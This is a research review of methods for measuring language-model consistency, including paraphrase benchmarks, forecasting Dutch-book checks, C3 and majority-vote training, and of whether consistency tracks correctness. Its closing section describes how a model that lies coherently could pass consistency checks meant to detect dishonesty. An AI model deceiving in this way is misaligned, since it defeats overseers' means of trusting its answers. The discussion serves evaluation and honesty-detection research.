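Gu and Chen describe the score for each kind of rewriting as the share of families in which both the base answer and the rewritten answer are right. That cannot be correct, because o4-mini scored 99.1% on negation flips but answered only 98.6% of the base questions correctly. The scores seem to measure whether the two answers are consistent with each other.

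On that reading, about 163 of GPT-5.4-mini's 1,400 answers to rewritten questions, or 12%, conflicted with its base answer. A single conflict makes a whole family inconsistent, so these conflicts caused about 40% of families to fail. The family score of 60.3% can therefore make the model seem less consistent on individual questions than it was.

GPT-5.4-mini had far more trouble with logical rewriting than with the passive voice. Gu and Chen conclude that logic is the source of the inconsistency, but Claude Sonnet 4 did about equally well on all three kinds of question in the table, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse on the passive voice than on the other two.

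The labels also cover a mixture of changes. In the family that starts with "Is it true that cats are mammals?", the "passive" version asks whether the statement is accurate, and the "contrapositive" version asks whether someone who claimed that cats are not mammals would be incorrect. Neither is a passive or a contrapositive in the usual sense.

Some double negations may also confuse people. A reader could take "Is it NOT the case that …?" as a request for confirmation, like "Isn't it the case that …?", and answer "yes" instead of "no", or vice versa. Gu and Chen checked the questions and answers by hand, but they did not measure agreement between annotators or how natural people found the wording.

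### Why more reasoning helped and hurt

GPT-5.4 had the same family score with and without reasoning because large changes in different categories cancelled out. Each category has 50 families.

| Category | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | 50% | 94% |
| Propositional logic | 86% | 100% |
| Conditional fallacies | 84% | 98% |
| Quantifiers | 92% | 20% |
| Syllogisms | 94% | 94% |
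| De Morgan's laws | 100% | 100% |
| Inference in several steps | 100% | 100% |

Nested negation suits step-by-step reasoning. One question puts three negations in front of the claim that cats are mammals and asks whether the result is true. Two of the negations cancel, which leaves "cats are not mammals", so the answer is no. A model that works through the sentence before answering can remove the negations in pairs, which is not possible if it has to answer immediately.

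This explanation is plausible but untested. When Gu and Chen told GPT-5.4 to think step by step, its overall score stayed at 86.6%, though gains in one category could again have offset losses in another.

The failures on quantifiers have a clearer immediate cause. GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to five of the 250 quantifier questions without reasoning and to 119 with reasoning. All 119 were wrong according to the answer key, while the other 131 answers with reasoning were correct. Gu and Chen attribute the errors to excessive caution.

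The model may also have applied a stricter standard of logic than the answer key. Most people would conclude from "All the guests are doctors" that some guests are doctors. In modern formal logic this does not follow, because the first sentence is also true if there are no guests. A model using this standard could reasonably answer "Cannot be determined". If many of the quantifier questions have this form, part of the drop reflects a disagreement about what the sentences mean.

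### Coherent answers that fail

CRTBench's score combines correctness with consistency, as the strictest measure for ParaRel does. A model that treated cats as fish and answered every version accordingly would fail the family of questions without contradicting itself. A model that answered "Cannot be determined" to all five questions would also fail. Its answers would be consistent, because if the premises do not determine whether the ground is wet, they also do not determine whether it is not wet.

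The published counts show that this flaw had only a small effect on GPT-5.4's quantifier score. With reasoning, the model failed 40 of the 50 families. It answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times: 38 on double negations, 26 on quantifier rewrites, 26 on negation flips, 24 on base questions and five on the remaining version. It can therefore have given that answer to every version in at most five families. In at least 35 of the failed families, it answered some versions correctly and said that others had no definite answer, which is a contradiction because the same facts cannot both settle a question and leave it open.

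The flaw matters even less for GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning. It got only about four base questions wrong, so at most about four of its 139 failed families could contain answers that are wrong but consistent with each other. In the rest, a correct base answer conflicts with at least one wrong answer to a rewritten question.

### Relative consistency

A more accurate model will usually get more families of questions entirely right, even if it has no particular tendency to be consistent. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, therefore compare a model with hypothetical models that give the same number of right answers but have their errors randomly placed among the questions. Relative consistency is the share of these hypothetical models that get no more families entirely right than the real model does.

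Suppose a test has five pairs of questions, and a model gets eight of the ten answers right. There are 45 ways to place the two errors:

- In 5 of them, both errors fall in one pair, which leaves four pairs fully correct.
- In 40 of them, the errors fall in different pairs, which leaves three pairs fully correct.

A model with four correct pairs has a relative consistency of 45/45 = 100%. A model with three has 40/45 = 89%, which sounds good but is the lowest score any arrangement could give. With so few pairs, the measure hardly separates the best result from the worst.

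For n pairs, a right answers and c fully correct pairs, the number of arrangements is

C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c),

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c items from n. The first factor chooses the fully correct pairs. The second chooses the pairs with one right answer, and the third chooses which answer in each of those pairs is right. For the example with c = 3, this gives 10 × 1 × 4 = 40.

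Relative consistency can favour a model that has fewer right answers and fewer correct pairs. Johnson and Marasović describe two models on 100 pairs, one with 130 of 200 answers right and 45 correct pairs, and another with 150 right and 55 correct pairs. Placing the right answers at random would produce about 42 correct pairs for the first model and 56 for the second, so their relative consistencies are 93.0% and 37.1%. A user should still prefer the second model. The measure is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a training method makes answers more consistent or only more accurate.

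Two models from earlier research had almost the same ordinary consistency but very different relative consistency. A reading-comprehension model got 17.6% of its pairs fully right with an accuracy of 40.1%, and its relative consistency was 97.8%. A grammar-analysis model got 17.3% of its pairs fully right with an accuracy of 55.3%, and its relative consistency was close to zero.

The calculation assumes that all questions are equally hard. If some pairs are easy and others hard, right answers will cluster in the easy pairs, and a model can get a high score without any tendency to treat related questions alike. Johnson and Marasović acknowledge this. They also advise against using the measure for most groups larger than two, so it does not suit CRTBench's families of five.

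Relative consistency can, however, be applied to a base question and one rewritten version. GPT-5.4-mini's answers conflicted on about 80 of the 290 pairs with a contrapositive. Suppose it got all 290 base questions right, so that each error falls in a different pair. If the 80 errors were instead spread at random over both forms of the question, five or six pairs would typically contain two of them. The chance that none did, which is the model's relative consistency in this case, would be about 0.2%. Random mistakes are therefore a poor explanation for its failures, which come overwhelmingly from one form of the question.

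### Later tests

Two studies from October 2026 extend this evidence, although neither tests a model newer than GPT-5.4. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) compares the answers of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models to complementary questions, such as whether a claim is true and whether it is false. For every model, the mismatch between these answers was larger than the effect of paraphrasing. Adding an explicit "not" increased the mismatch for Qwen and Llama but reduced it for Gemma, so difficulty with the word "not" cannot fully explain it.

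*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) tests whether a model can keep applying one simple rule as the problem grows. A program puts between 4 and 1,024 people in a line and describes each neighbouring pair in a sentence such as "Joseph is in front of James", with the sentences in random order. The model must say whether one of the two people at the ends is in front of the other. A second version rewrites some of the sentences, for example as "James is behind Joseph", and shuffles them again, which leaves the right answer unchanged.

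Jiang and Zhai avoid CRTBench's main ambiguity by reporting three shares for each set of pairs: both answers right (R), both wrong (D) and exactly one right (U). These add up to 1, and

average accuracy = R + U/2, agreement = R + D.

GPT-5-mini got exactly one version right in 32.9% of pairs, even though its accuracy was similar on the original problems (70.0%) and the rewritten ones (72.0%). Accuracy barely changed because the switches from right to wrong nearly balanced those from wrong to right.

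High agreement can be just as misleading. On a second task, in which models had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a list of "if" rules, Qwen3.5 27B agreed with itself 82.0% of the time, but almost a third of that agreement was on wrong answers. Disabling selected parts of Qwen3 8B raised its agreement on the ordering task from 81.0% to 93.0% but lowered its accuracy on both versions.

Accuracy also depended on vocabulary. GPT-4.1 was 93.1% accurate when the problems used "in front of" and "behind", but 70.9% accurate when the same problems used "left" and "right". It answered yes to 78% of the left-right questions, although yes was correct for only half of them.

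More reasoning greatly improved GPT-5.4's performance on lines of up to 1,024 people, but its performance fell sharply in a separate test with 2,048 people. Each cell gives accuracy on the original version, accuracy on the rewritten version and agreement, in percent.

| Reasoning effort | 4 to 1,024 people | 2,048 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1, 82.6, 79.2 | 67.0, 67.5, 60.5 |
| Low | 97.7, 96.9, 96.0 | 64.5, 53.0, 82.5 |
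| Medium | 99.4, 98.8, 98.4 | 85.0, 61.5, 68.5 |
| High | 99.9, 99.4, 99.4 | 94.0, 65.0, 67.0 |

With 2,048 people, GPT-5.4's answers agreed with each other most often at low effort, when its accuracy on the rewritten version was close to chance. Jiang and Zhai's chance-adjusted score for this result implies that the model gave the same yes-or-no answer about 90% of the time.

Jiang and Zhai used a different method to choose which sentences to rewrite in the problems with 2,048 people, so the drop there is not purely an effect of length. A longer line also does not necessarily require more steps of reasoning. The person at the front is never behind anyone, so a single sentence about either person in the question is enough to answer it. The failures may therefore come from trouble finding or reading the relevant sentence among two thousand others.

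Training had mixed effects on a smaller model, Qwen3.5 9B. Fine-tuning on worked examples brought it to 100% on the kinds of comparison in the training data, but left its agreement on "in front of" and "behind" at 57% to 58%, the same as before. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, with a bonus for agreement between versions, transferred better, raising average agreement on twelve unseen kinds of comparison from 60.0% to 83.5%. But on "in front of" and "behind", agreement was still no better than chance for lines of 256 people or more.

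## Consistency as a sign of correctness

People cannot always check a model's answers directly. Nobody can yet grade a forecast for 2035, and no human player can reliably grade a single move by a chess program that beats every grandmaster. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) argue in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that people can still find errors by checking whether related answers are consistent. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives only 40% for the group stage, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, whatever happens in the tournament.

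### Chess, forecasts and court decisions

Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. Leela scores a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). The researchers compared its scores for positions that should be equally good. The table shows how often the scores differed by more than a given amount.

| Change that should not affect the score | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
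|---|---|---|---|
| Turning or reflecting a board without pawns | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move Leela recommends | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The first row is highest partly because each board had seven altered versions, and Fluri and colleagues counted the largest difference.

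Large failures were rare, but they did occur. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%. Searching eight times as many positions before each estimate cut the number of failures only by a factor of three to seven. An algorithm that searched for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did, so finding no failures in random positions is weak evidence that a program is free of them.

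They then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for forecasts. Each rule has a violation score from 0 to 1, and the table shows the share of cases that scored above 0.2.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrased questions get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts move in the only possible direction, as when a world record can only get faster | 42.0% | 16.0% |
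| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better except on the last rule, Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues suggest that complicated rules may keep exposing errors as models improve. But the last row is not directly comparable with the first, because the score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the gap between the two sides of the equation. A gap of 0.04 is enough to reach a score of 0.2, while for negation the total has to be off by 0.2.

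In a test of legal decisions, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then decided again after each suspect's criminal record was made better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail at first but granted it to the same suspect with a worse record. This low rate does not show that the other decisions were right. The model was given only a few facts about each suspect, and a crude rule, such as refusing bail to anyone with a previous conviction, would always pass this test.

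A second legal model, based on BERT, predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording the fact it relied on most reversed half of its "no violation" predictions, while rewording a random fact rarely changed its predictions.

### Betting against a model's forecasts

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested ten rules for forecasts. Three of them are:

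- Negation: P(A) + P(not A) = 1.
- Conjunction: P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1.
- Conditional probability: P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B).

To put all ten on one scale, they calculate the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model. Suppose a model gives an event a 60% probability and its negation 50%. A trader could sell one ticket for $0.60 that pays $1 if the event happens, and another for $0.50 that pays $1 if it does not. The trader collects $1.10, pays out $1 and keeps $0.10.

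This simple version treats probabilities of 60% and 50% for an event and its negation as no worse than 89% and 1%, because both totals miss 100% by ten points. Yet the second pair is a far more serious error, because if the event has an 89% chance, its negation should have 11%, not 1%. Paleka and colleagues therefore use a market in which prices move as the trader bets. Moving a statement's price from p to p′ earns the trader log(p′/p) if the statement is true and log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it is false.

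In the example, the trader's best choice is to move the event from 60% to about 55% and its negation from 50% to about 45%. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.086 on the first price and gains 0.096 on the second, a profit of about 0.01. The profit is the same if the event does not happen. In general, for an event at p and its negation at q,

guaranteed profit = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

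For 89% and 1%, this gives 0.057, more than five times as much. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure.

They tested forecasters built on eight models, with and without written reasoning. The questions came from prediction websites and news articles, and all had known outcomes, so the researchers could also measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a 70% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.09. A positive correlation in the table means less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

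| Rule | o1-mini's failures: websites, news | Correlation with Brier score: websites, news |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Conjunction | 24%, 23% | 0.68, 0.54 |
| Conditional probability | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
| All ten rules | – | 0.62, 0.49 |

The conjunction rule is easier to satisfy because it allows a range of values. If two events have probabilities of 60% and 70%, the probability of both can be anything from 30% to 60%.

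Performance on the conditional probability test was the best guide to accuracy. On news questions, forecasters that did better on the negation test tended to be less accurate, possibly because a forecaster can pass that test by always answering 50%. Answering 50% to everything fails the conditional probability test, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

The correlations come from a small group of forecasters, and general ability explains some of them. The models' error rates on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, correlated at 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, so all ten rules together predicted accuracy only a little better than an ordinary exam did. The advantage of the rules is that they can be applied without waiting for the outcomes. Testing on past events also avoids the wait, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and colleagues, 2026) warns that information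 about the outcomes can leak into such tests.

### A newer test on share prices

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested fifteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. (A "Dutch book" is a set of bets that wins whatever happens.) Each model saw 60 days of a share's returns and gave probabilities for 14 overlapping ranges of the next day's return, each in a separate conversation. One model gave two neighbouring ranges 40.00% and 38.33%, which add up to 78.33%, but gave the combined range 81.67%.

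The guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models ranked in nearly the same order by consistency as by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91. However, their Brier scores all fell between 0.197 and 0.216, and only 32 of the 105 pairwise differences were statistically clear. Some models may also have seen the actual share prices in training, which would improve both their accuracy and their consistency.

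GPT-OSS-120B became less consistent when the user added "I had coffee this morning, by the way." The inconsistency almost disappeared when the model had to give all 14 probabilities at once. Chance variation did not explain the inconsistency, since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five attempts, so repeating each question would have revealed little.

### Majority voting

Where chance variation matters, a tester can sample several answers and choose one by majority vote. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites a result for Google's PaLM 540B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A single worked solution was right 56.5% of the time, and a majority vote among 40 solutions was right 74.4% of the time.

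Voting can pick the right answer even when most attempts are wrong. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time, the right answer will win when enough samples are drawn. But if one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, that answer will win, and drawing more samples makes the error more certain.

The size of the majority can also measure confidence, much as semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT use the spread of repeated answers.

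### C3: adding a neutral sentence

A model may repeat an answer 30 times only because it was given the same words each time. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) therefore tests whether the answers stay the same when the context changes, using a measure called Cross-Contextual Consistency (C3).

1. GPT-4.1 writes sentences on the same topic as a question that do not affect its answer. For a question about visitor numbers at Buckingham Palace, one is "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend."
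2. The tested model answers the original question 30 times.
3. It answers 30 more times with one of these sentences in front of the question.
4. The score is 1 minus the distance between the two sets of answers.

Suppose a question asks when a record came out. Without the added sentences, 24 of 30 answers are 2019 and six are 2018. With them, 15 are 2019 and 15 are 2018. Nine of the 30 answers have shifted, so a simple measure gives a distance of 0.3 and a C3 of 0.7. Wu and colleagues use a more general statistic, maximum mean discrepancy, which also works for longer texts.

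Under this definition, C3 can be 1 even when the model is only guessing between two years. This happens if the answers split 15 to 15 in both conditions, because the distance is then 0. Measuring how often the original answers agree with each other would reveal the uncertainty.

Wu and colleagues compared C3 with other measures on sixteen models. The table gives AUROC, which here is the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one.

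| Test | C3 | Agreement among repeated answers | Agreement across paraphrases | Model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| FActScore (biographies) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
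| MMLU (high school statistics) | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

C3 came first on every test, usually by a few points. It needs 60 answers to each question.

On the statistics questions, C3's average score of 0.597 means that it would rank a right answer above a wrong one only about 60 times in 100. That makes it little better than chance for deciding which answers to trust. The score varied widely between models. It reached 0.793 for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.753 for GPT-4.1, but was below 0.55 for nine of the sixteen models.

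Stable errors may be part of the reason. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of statistics questions with low accuracy and high C3, where an added sentence did not change the wrong answer. They suggest that models consistently misunderstand certain statistical concepts. "Low" and "high" are relative to the median across all six tests, so the cluster shows that stable errors were relatively common in statistics but not how many there were.

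### Why consistency might track correctness

Liang and colleagues call the optimistic view "Consistency Is (Almost) Correctness". They argue that a model's training text contains far more correct claims than incorrect ones, but the model learns all of them with some uncertainty. Making the model more consistent strengthens the claims it already rates as more likely. Most of these are correct, so overall accuracy should rise.

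They accept that errors grow stronger as well, and they limit the argument to questions that the training text covers. Even if most of that text is correct, on some subjects a popular myth may appear more often than its correction, and greater consistency would then strengthen the myth.

Tan and colleagues found that larger models made no fewer of the errors that recur in every sample. They suggest that misconceptions in the training data may be one cause. These errors are also harder to detect from a model's activations. A classifier trained on Llama 3.1 8B's activations had an AUROC of 0.92 for science errors that varied between samples, but 0.79 for those that stayed the same. Adding activations from a second model that read the same answers raised the AUROC for the consistent errors to 0.87.

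### Training a model on the check

Once developers train a model to pass a consistency check, a good score becomes weaker evidence of accuracy. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o mini related questions and adjusts its answers to remove the profit a trader could make from their inconsistencies. The forecaster became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other rules or in accuracy. Similarly, when Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

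Developers can also reward a model in training for agreeing with its own majority answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, this training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, even if that answer is wrong. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after 500 training steps as it converged on a single output. Only models with extra mathematical training benefited from the method. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), another Qwen model's agreement with itself rose much faster under majority-vote training than under training with correct answers, without a matching gain in accuracy.

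Yet majority-vote training often works well. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain why in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step combines the changes from a batch of questions. If the model's errors are unrelated, the changes they produce point in different directions and largely cancel out, while the correct answers push the model in a common direction.

In the first batch for one Qwen model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the researchers estimate that the combined step still made the correct answer more likely on 82% of them. Reversing up to 30% of the correct labels at random left the direction of the step unchanged, but reversing the same share by a common rule ruined it. Wilson and colleagues therefore expect the method to fail on widely held misconceptions and when a model sees the same questions so often that its errors build up. Training with correct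 answers still produced a better final model.

### A model that lies consistently

Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks could help detect a dishonest model, assuming that consistency is easier for a model that tells the truth. This is plausible if the model lies carelessly. For example, a model that reversed every true answer would pass a negation test but could fail a conjunction test. If A is true and B is false, it would deny A but affirm "A and B".

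A model that described one coherent false situation would pass both tests. Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. These forecasts don't contradict each other, so there is no contradiction for a set of bets to exploit.

Coherence can make a deception more convincing. When language models in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) wrongly judged deceptive texts to be truthful, "Consistency and Coherence" was among the most common reasons they gave.

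Consistency is also an unreliable sign of correctness when it is measured inside the model. Some methods search a model's activations for a way to divide statements into two groups so that a statement and its negation always fall in opposite groups, in the hope that one group will contain the true statements. But *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) describes how such a method can sort statements by some other conspicuous feature of the text. The resulting labels can be perfectly consistent but unrelated to whether the statements are true.
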